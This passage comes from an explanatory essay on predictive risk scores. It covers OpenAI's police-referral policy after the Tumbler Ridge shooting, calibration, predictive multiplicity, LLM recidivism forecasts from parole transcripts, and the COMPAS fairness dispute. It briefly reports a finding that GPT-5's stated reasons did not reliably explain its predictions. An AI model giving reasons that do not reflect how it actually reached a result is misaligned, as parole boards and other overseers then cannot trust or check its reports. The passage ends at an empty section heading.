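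OpenAI is also adding milder responses. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps do little harm to an innocent user, so they need much less certainty, but a determined person can easily get around them, as Van Rootselaar's second account shows.

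Courts in the United States may change how much a missed case costs OpenAI. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits at the start of September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the new suits allege OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies.

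By early December the province, survivors and witnesses were suing for negligence. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, but not those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as calling the chatbot's replies "a central issue", so the litigation concerns more than the failure to call the police. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police.

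If the plaintiffs win damages because OpenAI failed to make a referral, OpenAI and its competitors will have a strong financial reason to report more users. They will have no equally strong reason to avoid needless reports unless the people they wrongly report can also win damages.

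## Calibration, and what it says about one person

Comparing a risk score with a threshold makes sense only if the score is a reliable probability. A bank that holds every payment with a score above 4 per cent will hold far too many if only one in a thousand of them turns out to be fraudulent. The standard test is *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives many people a score of 20 per cent, about 20 per cent of them should reoffend. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, writes the condition as

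P(*Y* = 1 | *s*(*X*) = *r*) = *r* for every score *r*,

where *s*(*X*) is the score that the model gives to person *X*, and *Y* = 1 means that the outcome occurs. Nobody can check this on one man, because he either reoffends or does not, and a score of 20 per cent is compatible with both.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Suppose that 3,000 people leave prison and 600 of them reoffend. A flat model gives everyone a score of 20 per cent. An age model gives 5 per cent to the 2,000 people who are 25 or over and 50 per cent to the 1,000 who are younger. If 100 of the older group and 500 of the younger group reoffend, both models are perfectly calibrated. A third model halves all the age model's scores. Each model flags anyone with a score of at least 50 per cent:

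| | Flat model | Age model | Halved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 20% | 5% or 50% | 2.5% or 25% |
| Calibrated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | No flags | 50% | No flags |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.136 |

The three models are equally accurate, since each classifies 2,400 of the 3,000 people correctly. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the halved model ranks people as well as the age model does, although all its probabilities are wrong.

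The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. For a man with a forecast of 50 per cent who reoffends, the squared difference is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Lower scores are better. The score gets worse when probabilities are wrong and when a model fails to separate high-risk people from low-risk ones, but readers cannot tell from the score alone which fault is responsible. The score also depends on the base rate. A flat forecast, which gives everyone the base rate *b*, has a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.16 in this example but only about 0.01 if the outcome occurs in 1 per cent of cases. A low Brier score is therefore impressive only if it is clearly lower than the flat forecast's.

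### Checking a set of scores

To check calibration, analysts wait until the forecast period is over, group people with similar scores, and compare each group's average score with the share who reoffended. They then work out how large a difference chance could produce. If *n* people each have a probability *r* of reoffending, the standard error of the observed rate is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), and the rate will fall within two standard errors of *r* in about 19 out of 20 samples.

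The probation service's "very high" band for serious violence begins at 6.9 per cent. If analysts check 400 people with that score, chance could easily produce an observed rate between 4.4 and 9.4 per cent. With 10,000 people, the range is 6.4 to 7.4 per cent. A small study that finds no miscalibration may therefore have been too small to detect any. In a very large study, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so analysts should also report its size.

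Anyone checking calibration should look hardest at scores near the threshold. If people with a score of 0.5 per cent actually have a 1 per cent chance of reoffending, few decisions change. The same relative error at 5 per cent would keep people who belong in the "very high" band out of it. An average over everyone can hide such errors, because scores that are too high for some people can cancel out scores that are too low for others.

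*Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the Ministry of Justice's predictors on people who were in the prison and probation system in 2018. Most were well calibrated overall, meaning that average forecasts across all offenders were close to actual rates. The predictor for offences involving indecent images of children ranked people excellently but forecast too few offences. Staff could still have used it to decide whom to assess first, but comparing its scores with a fixed threshold would have missed people who should have been above it. The predictor for contact sexual offences was even further from the actual rate, and its ranking was only acceptable.

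In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid explains why being right on average is a weak test. He imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain. The forecaster is calibrated, but on the odd-numbered days alone, it rained either every time or never. Dawid therefore proposes stricter tests, ending with one that requires calibration on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the information the forecaster had.

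### Drift and new places

A calibrated model can become miscalibrated without anyone changing it, which statisticians call *drift*. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Of the people released between 2010 and 2014, 44 per cent returned to prison under a new sentence within five years, compared with 29 per cent of those released in 2019. A model that had learned only the earlier rate would have overestimated the later group's average risk by half. The later group may have reoffended less, or courts may have imprisoned fewer of those who did, especially as the pandemic fell within their five years.

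Moving a tool to another country can have the same effect. Researchers developed OxRec, which forecasts violent reoffending, using data on Swedish prisoners. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on English prisoners and found that it systematically underestimated their risk. It was well calibrated after they updated it. The simplest kind of update multiplies everyone's odds by the same constant, which keeps people in the same order. For example, a 10 per cent probability means odds of 1 to 9, and doubling them gives 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Analysts need local outcomes to choose the constant, so an authority that buys a foreign tool cannot know on the first day whether its scores are right.

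Calibration also depends on which outcome the model forecasts. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe an American model that forecast patients' medical costs well, but hospitals wanted to know how ill the patients were. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Similarly, a recidivism score can match recorded convictions without matching crimes committed.

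### Inspections at sea and fraud alerts

A model can score well on one measure and still be of little practical use. *Applying Machine Learning Models for Decision Support in Maritime Surveillance* (Nunes, 2025) describes a master's project with the Portuguese Navy. Nunes trained four kinds of model on data from 15,323 ship inspections between 2014 and 2024. The models used the vessel type, month, day of the week, time of day and location, to within a square of ten by ten nautical miles. Nunes left out the ships' names and registration numbers because the aim was to choose patrol areas.

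He tested the models on 3,043 inspections, of which 451 had found a presumed offender. The most precise model, a decision tree, flagged 14 inspections and was right about 10 of them, a precision of 71 per cent. With so few flags, its true precision could plausibly be from about 45 to 88 per cent. The tree missed the other 441 presumed offenders, so its *recall*, the share of presumed offenders that it caught, was 2 per cent. Its accuracy was 85.4 per cent, but a model that never flagged anything would have achieved 85.2 per cent.

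All four models had a Brier score of 0.12, which Nunes takes as a sign of good agreement between forecasts and outcomes. He compares it with 0.34 for random forecasts, but forecasting the base rate of 14.8 per cent every time would have scored about 0.126, so the models barely improved on the base rate. When Nunes used the tree to compare patrol areas, it gave almost all of them a probability of about 17 per cent. Such a forecast may be nearly calibrated, but a captain can't use it to decide where to go.

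Nunes also trained the models on data with extra artificial offenders, so that offences were as common as lawful inspections. The tree's recall rose to 57 per cent, but its precision fell to 21 per cent and its Brier score worsened to 0.22. These results are what one would expect if the model gave probabilities that were too high because offenders were far more common in its training data than at sea.

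Scores can be right even when precision is low. Banks seldom publish the precision of their fraud alerts, but *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that only one in five card payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent. If the scores of the flagged payments average 20 per cent, that is what calibration requires. The bank has chosen to act on a one-in-five chance, and a customer who thinks that too low should object to the threshold. Better information can also help. Wedge and colleagues cut false positives by 54 per cent on one bank's data by using more detail about how each card had been used before. The one-in-five estimate is old and concerns cards, so it is a poor guide to the alerts that banks now use for transfers.

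### One man, four probabilities

Suppose that Daniel, one of the 3,000 people leaving prison in the invented example, is 23 and has a settled home. The flat model gives him a 20 per cent chance of reoffending and the age model gives him 50 per cent. A housing model gives 50 per cent to the 1,000 people without a settled home and 5 per cent to everyone else, including Daniel. The table shows how many people in each group reoffended:

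| | No settled home | Settled home |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 450 of 800 (56%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| 25 or over | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 1,800 (3%) |

All three models are calibrated, and the age and housing models also have the same AUC and Brier score. But if the authorities intensively supervise everyone whose estimated risk is above 30 per cent, Daniel's treatment depends on which model they use. Using both his age and his housing gives a fourth estimate, 25 per cent.

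Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Daniel belongs to many groups with different rates of reoffending, and the rates alone do not show which group to use. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, suggested using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but people can disagree about what counts as reliable, and each added fact about Daniel leaves fewer people from whom to calculate a rate. With enough facts, the group contains only Daniel, and whether he will reoffend is not yet known.

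Some theorists hoped to avoid the problem by defining probability differently, for instance as a rational degree of belief. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability. Someone who believes that Daniel has a 25 per cent chance of reoffending still has to say which facts the belief is based on. Hu quotes Hájek's view that the prospects for a theory of the right reference class "are dim".

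Hu uses the problem to argue against the common claim that if scores are calibrated for each race, a given score means the same for everybody. In her example, a score of 8 out of 10 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance among both black and white people. Emily, a white woman of 20, has that score. But among people who score 8, the rate is 67.5 per cent for women and 70 per cent for white women of Emily's age. Requiring calibration in every possible group would not help, because only a perfect predictor could achieve it. For any other model, someone could define a group made up of the people it got wrong.

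*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) answers that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem", since people can choose which groups matter to them and use a method that is calibrated for those groups. A sensible authority would do this, but somebody still has to choose the groups, and Daniel would choose differently from a prison governor. Treating this choice as a decision is progress, because officials can explain it and others can criticise it, but it does not settle what Daniel's number should be.

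### Making models agree

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a method for calibrating a model on many overlapping groups at once. Analysts first list the groups, such as young people, people without a settled home, and young people without a settled home. They then look for a group whose average score differs from the observed rate, adjust its members' scores, and repeat. Each substantial adjustment reduces the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process ends. The groups must be large enough to measure. Two models can also both be calibrated on every listed group and still give many people different scores.

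*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) presents a way to use such disagreements. If two models disagree substantially about many people, analysts can measure the outcomes of those people as a group, and the result must show that at least one model is wrong. The analysts correct that model and compare the two again, repeating the process until the models agree about almost everyone.

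The age and housing models, for example, disagree about 400 people: the 200 young people with a settled home, including Daniel, and the 200 older people without one. Records show that 25 per cent of each group reoffended, so both models were wrong about both groups. When analysts change those scores to 25 per cent, the models agree about everyone and their Brier score improves from 0.115 to 0.108. But Roth and colleagues stress that the method guarantees only that the models will agree, not that they will be right. Here, both still give 50 per cent to young people without a settled home, of whom 56 per cent reoffended.

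It also requires both sides to accept the data. If Daniel's lawyer thinks that police record offences by some groups more thoroughly than by others, comparing models against police records will not settle the argument. The models may also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts or using the score most favourable to the person, which is practical for an authority if there are few such cases.

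### Seventy-eight models for Catalan prisons

Organisations usually deploy one model without looking for others that perform equally well. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when equally good models make different forecasts about the same person. Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens, using 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons. They built 78 simple scoring systems that had similar error rates but weighted the same facts quite differently. Two systems chosen at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91 per cent of the time.

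That is better than earlier research on recidivism data might suggest, perhaps because Singh and Castillo kept only models that had similar error rates across groups and lowered the score of anyone who made progress in rehabilitation. But all 78 systems gave the same result for only about 70 per cent of people. For the other 30 per cent, at least one equally defensible system would have given the opposite result. The 30 per cent figure matters more to a prisoner who wants to know whether his result was arbitrary. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the threshold, which is another reason to check those scores most carefully.

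Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the systems produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. They compared this policy with RisCanvi on the people released in 2019. These are the approximate results for every 1,000 people:

| | RisCanvi | Lowest score of the 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to prison and flagged | 46 of 290 | 200 of 290 |
| Did not return but flagged | 37 of 710 | 197 of 710 |
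| Overall accuracy | 71.5% | 71.2% |

RisCanvi missed 84 per cent of the people who returned to prison, and its accuracy was barely higher than the 71 per cent it would have had by flagging nobody. The new policy finds far more of them but also flags five times as many people who stay out of prison. Singh and Castillo prefer it because they give equal weight to the error rates for people who return and people who do not. Under the threshold formula, the better choice depends on what happens to those who are flagged. The new policy would be better for deciding whom to offer help with housing, but could be worse for deciding whom to refuse parole.

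The policy also succeeds partly because it corrects scores that were too high. For the years 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo could train their models only on people who had already returned to prison, since it was too early to be sure about the rest. As a result, about 55 per cent of the people in the training data had returned, compared with 29 per cent of those released in 2019. They acknowledge that this helps explain why choosing the lowest score worked so well. The policy might help less with properly recalibrated models.

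The policy is fair to people near the threshold, but it costs more than Roth and colleagues expected because almost a third of the cases here are doubtful.

### Language models that read parole hearings

Large language models widen the choice of forecasts because they can use facts that forms don't record. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) used seven of them to assess the risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings. They compared the results with those of a conventional machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables each. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, outperformed the conventional model.

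Earlier results were less favourable. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) tested language models on recidivism and found that they generally did worse than conventional models. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's forecasts added nothing to what the existing data already explained about defendants' reoffending, though little in those data predicted reoffending at all. That model had only a table of standard facts. In a parole hearing, a prisoner may describe his plans, his family and how he sees his crime, so the advantage in the newer study may come from the transcripts as much as from GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better still.

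113 cases are too few to check calibration. If researchers sorted them into ten groups by score, each would contain about eleven people, and one more arrest would raise a group's rate by about nine percentage points. A parole board would need a much larger test before comparing such scores with a threshold.

Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons in GPT-5's output did not reliably explain its predictions. This is a serious problem for a parole board. If the output lists the lack of a job offer as the reason for a man's high score, he may find a job and still have the same score. A points-based tool is less flexible, but anyone can recalculate the score and see which fact raised it.

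### Does a person have a true risk?

Even if Daniel has a real probability of reoffending, which the models are meant to estimate, outcomes alone could never reveal it. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain with one where God decided in advance, at random, which half of the days would be wet. Weather records would look the same in both. Similarly, if 20 per cent of a group reoffend, every member may have had a 20 per cent risk, or a fifth may have been certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) makes a similar point about medicine, where valid methods often give the same patient very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population.

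Dawid goes further and says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" He still thinks some forecasts are better than others. He showed that if two forecasters use the same information, and both stay calibrated on every subset the information can define, their forecasts must grow closer together. The information therefore almost determines the right probabilities. But this holds only in the long run, so it does not fix the number for any one person. Nor can any method guarantee passing all the calibration tests. More information can also change the answer. On this view, 20 per cent is a good forecast for Daniel if we know nothing about him, and 25 per cent is better once we know his age and housing.

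Daniel may have tendencies that make him more or less likely to offend, whether or not anyone knows about them, but those tendencies can change. Dawid discusses a model in which every failure makes the next one more likely, and notes that a new offence might raise the risk of further offences in the same way. If so, even a complete record of Daniel's life would show a risk that his earlier choices had helped to create, rather than one he had from the start. And even if he did have a fixed true risk, it would be of little use to a parole board that could not measure it.

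A standard for acting on scores can be fair without assuming that each person has a true risk. Courts decide whether the evidence of guilt is strong enough without supposing that the defendant has a true probability of being guilty. An authority that scores people can meet a similar standard by showing that its scores are calibrated near the threshold, that it has not ignored relevant facts it could easily have used, and that switching to an equally good model would not change its decision. The age model's score of 50 per cent fails this test for Daniel because the authority could have asked where he lives. The score of 25 per cent passes if no other available fact would change it much.

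The requirement to use relevant facts has limits. Dawid observes that forecasts based on very detailed information are harder to keep calibrated, and suggests that the law could set a short list of characteristics for courts to use. A short list would also protect people's privacy and make scores easier to check, but it would disadvantage people like Daniel if it left out housing. Dawid would let them appeal on the ground that the score left out something relevant, and would expect them to make a good case. Daniel could prove that he has a settled home, but not that it matters, because only the authority has records of the other 199 young people who had one. The authority should therefore have to compare his case with theirs when he asks.

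## Errors that fall unequally on different groups

Even well-calibrated scores can lead to mistakes that fall mostly on one group of people. Much of the argument about this concerns COMPAS, a recidivism score that some American courts use. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates a score between 1 and 10 from criminal records and a questionnaire on topics such as work, housing, drug use and friends' crimes. Race is not an input.

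### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. She had a juvenile record for misdemeanours, and she scored 8. A 41-year-old white man had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and he scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

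Two cases prove little, since any imperfect model will rank some pairs of people the wrong way round. But the reporters also obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
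|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Did not reoffend but flagged | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Reoffended but not flagged | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

COMPAS's *false-positive rate*, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. Its *missed-case rate*, the share of people with the outcome whom the model does not flag, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

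Northpointe replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups: 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants were rearrested. Other researchers found that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates, so a judge could interpret a score of 8 in much the same way whatever the defendant's race.

Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that both sides had used a flawed dataset. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they had received their scores by April 2014. It correctly left out people with later scores who had not reoffended, but it kept 998 who had. Without them, the base rate of reoffending falls from 51 to 43 per cent for Black defendants and from 39 to 30 per cent for white defendants. Precision falls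 to 55 and 49 per cent, so about half of the white defendants COMPAS flagged had no new arrest. The mistake affected only reoffenders, so the false-positive rates do not change and ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides had found different consequences of the same fact, the difference in base rates. Suppose that a share *b* of a group reoffends. If FNR is the missed-case rate, the model correctly flags a share *b*(1 − FNR) of the group. If PPV is the precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − *b*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate:

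FPR = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same missed-case rate, the last two factors are equal. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false-positive rate. Here is an invented example with 600 people in each group, a precision of 60 per cent and a missed-case rate of 30 per cent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
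| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 210 | 126 |
| Do not reoffend | 300 | 420 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged | 140 | 84 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

An authority could lower Group A's false-positive rate to 20 per cent, but this would change either how often a flag is right or how many reoffenders the model catches. If the model still caught 70 per cent of reoffenders in each group, a flag would be right 78 per cent of the time in Group A and 60 per cent in Group B. If the authority instead kept flags right 60 per cent of the time in both groups, the model would catch only 30 per cent of Group A's reoffenders. The future victims of those it missed, who may well belong to Group A too, would have reason to object.

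Chouldechova also shows that if a flag added a year to a sentence, then with ProPublica's false-positive rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 11 weeks longer than white defendants who would not. She found that the gap in false-positive rates remained among people with few previous offences, so longer criminal records do not fully explain it.

One might hope to avoid the conflict by giving judges probabilities instead of flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. Call the average score *y* for reoffenders and *x* for everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate,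 so

*b* = *by* + (1 − *b*)*x*, and therefore (1 − *b*)*x* = *b*(1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, this can be true only if *b* is also the same or the model is perfect, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to any method of producing the scores, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict. The conflict is much smaller for hidden cargo, because officers can search and become nearly certain before they detain anyone.

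### Women with scores that are too high

COMPAS treats men and women in almost the opposite way. Downey, in an excerpt from *Elements of Data Science*, repeated both sides' calculations for the two sexes, using ProPublica's original data:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 32% | 32% |
| Missed-case rate | 37% | 39% |
| Precision | 64% | 51% |

COMPAS passes ProPublica's test because its error rates for women and men are nearly equal, but it fails Northpointe's because a flagged woman is much less likely to reoffend than a flagged man. Downey found that women received scores one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk. The 998 extra reoffenders inflate precision for both sexes, but they are unlikely to explain the large gap in precision between them.

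Downey calculates that the threshold would have to be about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women to make flags equally reliable for both. The false-positive rates would then be 39 per cent for men and 9 per cent for women, and the model would miss 74 per cent of the women who reoffend. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Equal error rates may not be enough for fairness. If a court detains a woman because her score is 7, but would release a man with the same actual risk because his is 5, she has a good complaint, even if men and women who do not reoffend are equally likely to be flagged.

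### Which comparison matters morally

The philosopher Brian Hedden draws a stronger conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He considers eleven proposed criteria and argues that calibration within groups is the only one that fairness might require. He imagines that everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then sent at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 per cent.

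In Room A, 12 people have coins marked with a 75 per cent chance of heads and eight have coins marked 12.5 per cent. In Room B, ten have coins marked 60 per cent and ten have coins marked 40 per cent. Heads is predicted for everyone whose coin is marked above 50 per cent. If the coins land heads as often as marked, ten people in each room get heads. The false-positive rate is 30 per cent in Room A and 40 per cent in Room B, the missed-case rate is 10 per cent in Room A and 40 per cent in Room B, and precision is 75 per cent in Room A and 60 per cent in Room B. Nobody has treated anyone unfairly because of their room, and no better prediction is possible. The error rates differ because Room B has more people whose coins are close to 50 per cent.

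The example shows that unequal error rates do not by themselves prove unfairness, even when base rates are equal. Its main limit, which Hedden acknowledges, is that the rooms do not influence the coins. Race, by contrast, affects where people live, what work they find and how often police stop them, and some of these facts go into the score. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's reasoning therefore does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and some of the criteria he rejects may still be necessary for them.

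Hedden also accepts that calibration is not enough for fairness. In the invented example, an authority could study detailed records for Group B but give everyone in Group A a score of 50 per cent. The scores could be calibrated in both groups. But with a threshold of 40 per cent, the authority would flag all 300 people in Group A who would not reoffend, because it had not bothered to distinguish them from those who would.

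In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that equal precision across groups helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She illustrates the difference with a doctor who recommends rabies injections for a baby who is very unlikely to have the disease, because untreated rabies is fatal. The judge's decision likewise depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so Hellman compares the ratio of false-positive rates to missed-case rates across groups.

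For COMPAS, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which suggests that the courts were more willing to risk detaining a harmless Black person than a harmless white one. But the ratios can differ even when an algorithm uses the same threshold for everyone, as in Hedden's example of two rooms, where they are 3 and 1. Hellman can accept this because she regards unequal ratios as a sign of unfairness, not proof. They give officials a reason to check whether the data are biased or whether the model adds to an earlier injustice.

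According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others. The authority that gave everyone in Group A the same score would fail this test, but an authority that still had unequal error rates after trying every reasonable improvement would pass.

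Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that fairness requires even calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges everyone in the same way and correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the qualified and the unqualified applicants. Among those it considers qualified, 84 per cent of the men actually are, but only 27 per cent of the women.

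The committee's verdicts are therefore not equally reliable for both sexes, but few people would call the committee biased against men. Adding five points to each man's application would reduce the difference, but most people would think this favoured men unfairly. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no good reason to treat sentencing differently from hiring, so he concludes that calibration is not necessary in sentencing either. He is less sure of this conclusion than of the claim that the two cases should have the same answer.

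But the committee only judges whether each applicant is qualified. If it wrote "84 per cent likely to be qualified" on every successful woman's file, the statement would be false, and an employer who relied on it could make bad decisions. Officials compare risk scores with a threshold, so they should expect the scores to be calibrated for every large group they can check. Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that a miscalibrated score is inaccurate, not unfair, but this distinction makes little difference to a woman whom a court detains because her score is too high.

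### What an arrest measures

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated a new arrest as proof of reoffending. But police miss many offences, and they find more where they look harder. The American Civil Liberties Union calculated in 2013 that police were almost four times as likely to arrest Black people as white people for possessing marijuana, although surveys found similar rates of use.

Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people with risk scores, of whom 400 go on to offend. A model flags 70 per cent of the offenders and 20 per cent of the others in both places. Police arrest 75 per cent of offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 50 per cent in the lightly policed one. They never arrest an innocent person, and a flag has no effect on whether they catch someone. An analyst who has only arrest data will get these results:

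| | True figure in both places | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Precision | 70% | 52.5% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 27.1% | 32.5% |
| Missed-case rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The model treats the neighbourhoods identically, but judged by arrests, it now seems to overestimate the risk of people in the lightly policed one. If an analyst lowered their scores to correct this, the model would predict arrests more accurately but offending less accurately. The missed-case rate remains correct only under the assumption that being flagged does not affect a person's chance of arrest. If police watch flagged people more closely, they will catch more of them, and the missed-case rate will be wrong too.

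Relying on arrest data weakens both sides' arguments about COMPAS. Northpointe's scores were roughly calibrated to arrests, which does not show that they were calibrated to crime. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may have committed offences that nobody discovered. Policing may also account for part of the difference in base rates that makes the criteria conflict, but nobody can calculate how much without a separate measure of offending.

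Where police patrol distorts arrest records more for some offences than for others. ProPublica's definition of reoffending included driving with an expired licence, which police mostly discover when they stop a driver. Victims often report robberies, so arrests for robbery depend less on where officers patrol. Forecasting only violent crime would therefore reduce the distortion, but violent crime is rarer, so a larger share of the people flagged would usually be false positives. Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20 per cent were later arrested for one. Counting convictions instead of arrests would exclude people who were wrongly arrested and later cleared, but it would add any bias in the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

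Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that the state should not use those risks to justify coercion. She wants officials to respond to risk with support wherever they can. This rule is sensible for minor offences, where the arrest data are poor and the harm is small. It is harder to apply to serious violence, since judges who ignore a score still have to decide whom to release, and they usually rely on the same arrest records.

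### What American courts might accept

In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues searched American cases, statutes and regulations for rules that resemble these criteria. The Constitution guarantees "equal protection of the laws", but a difference in results between races does not usually violate that guarantee. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a police recruitment test that Black applicants failed more often, the Supreme Court held that such a difference was relevant but "not the sole touchstone" of discrimination. Claimants must also show that the government intended to discriminate. A court would therefore probably not forbid COMPAS, which does not use race, on the basis of ProPublica's figures alone.

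American law makes it easier to defend a single threshold with unequal error rates than to equalise those rates by setting different thresholds by race. An authority that set the threshold at 5 for white defendants and 7 for Black defendants would be classifying people by race. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to such rules, so the government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. They apply a milder test to distinctions based on sex, and usually a much milder one to distinctions based on age.

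Hellman thinks the law gives developers more freedom to use race in their models than many of them assume. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. A model could use race only to decide whether to count housing, which would make it more accurate for both groups. She argues that this is not necessarily unlawful discrimination. But she wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. Her proposal would probably face more resistance now.

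States disagree about whether risk assessments may use sex. Nguyen and colleagues report that Pennsylvania's rules explicitly allow it, while New Jersey bars pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, because it made the scores more accurate. If women reoffend less than men with similar records, a model that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk.

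California has a more useful rule, which requires public information about its pretrial tools, including risk levels and accuracy by race or ethnicity, gender and type of offence. Defence lawyers and researchers can use this information to find problems like the one with women's scores without building their own database, as ProPublica had to, although it does not settle which criterion matters most.

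### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

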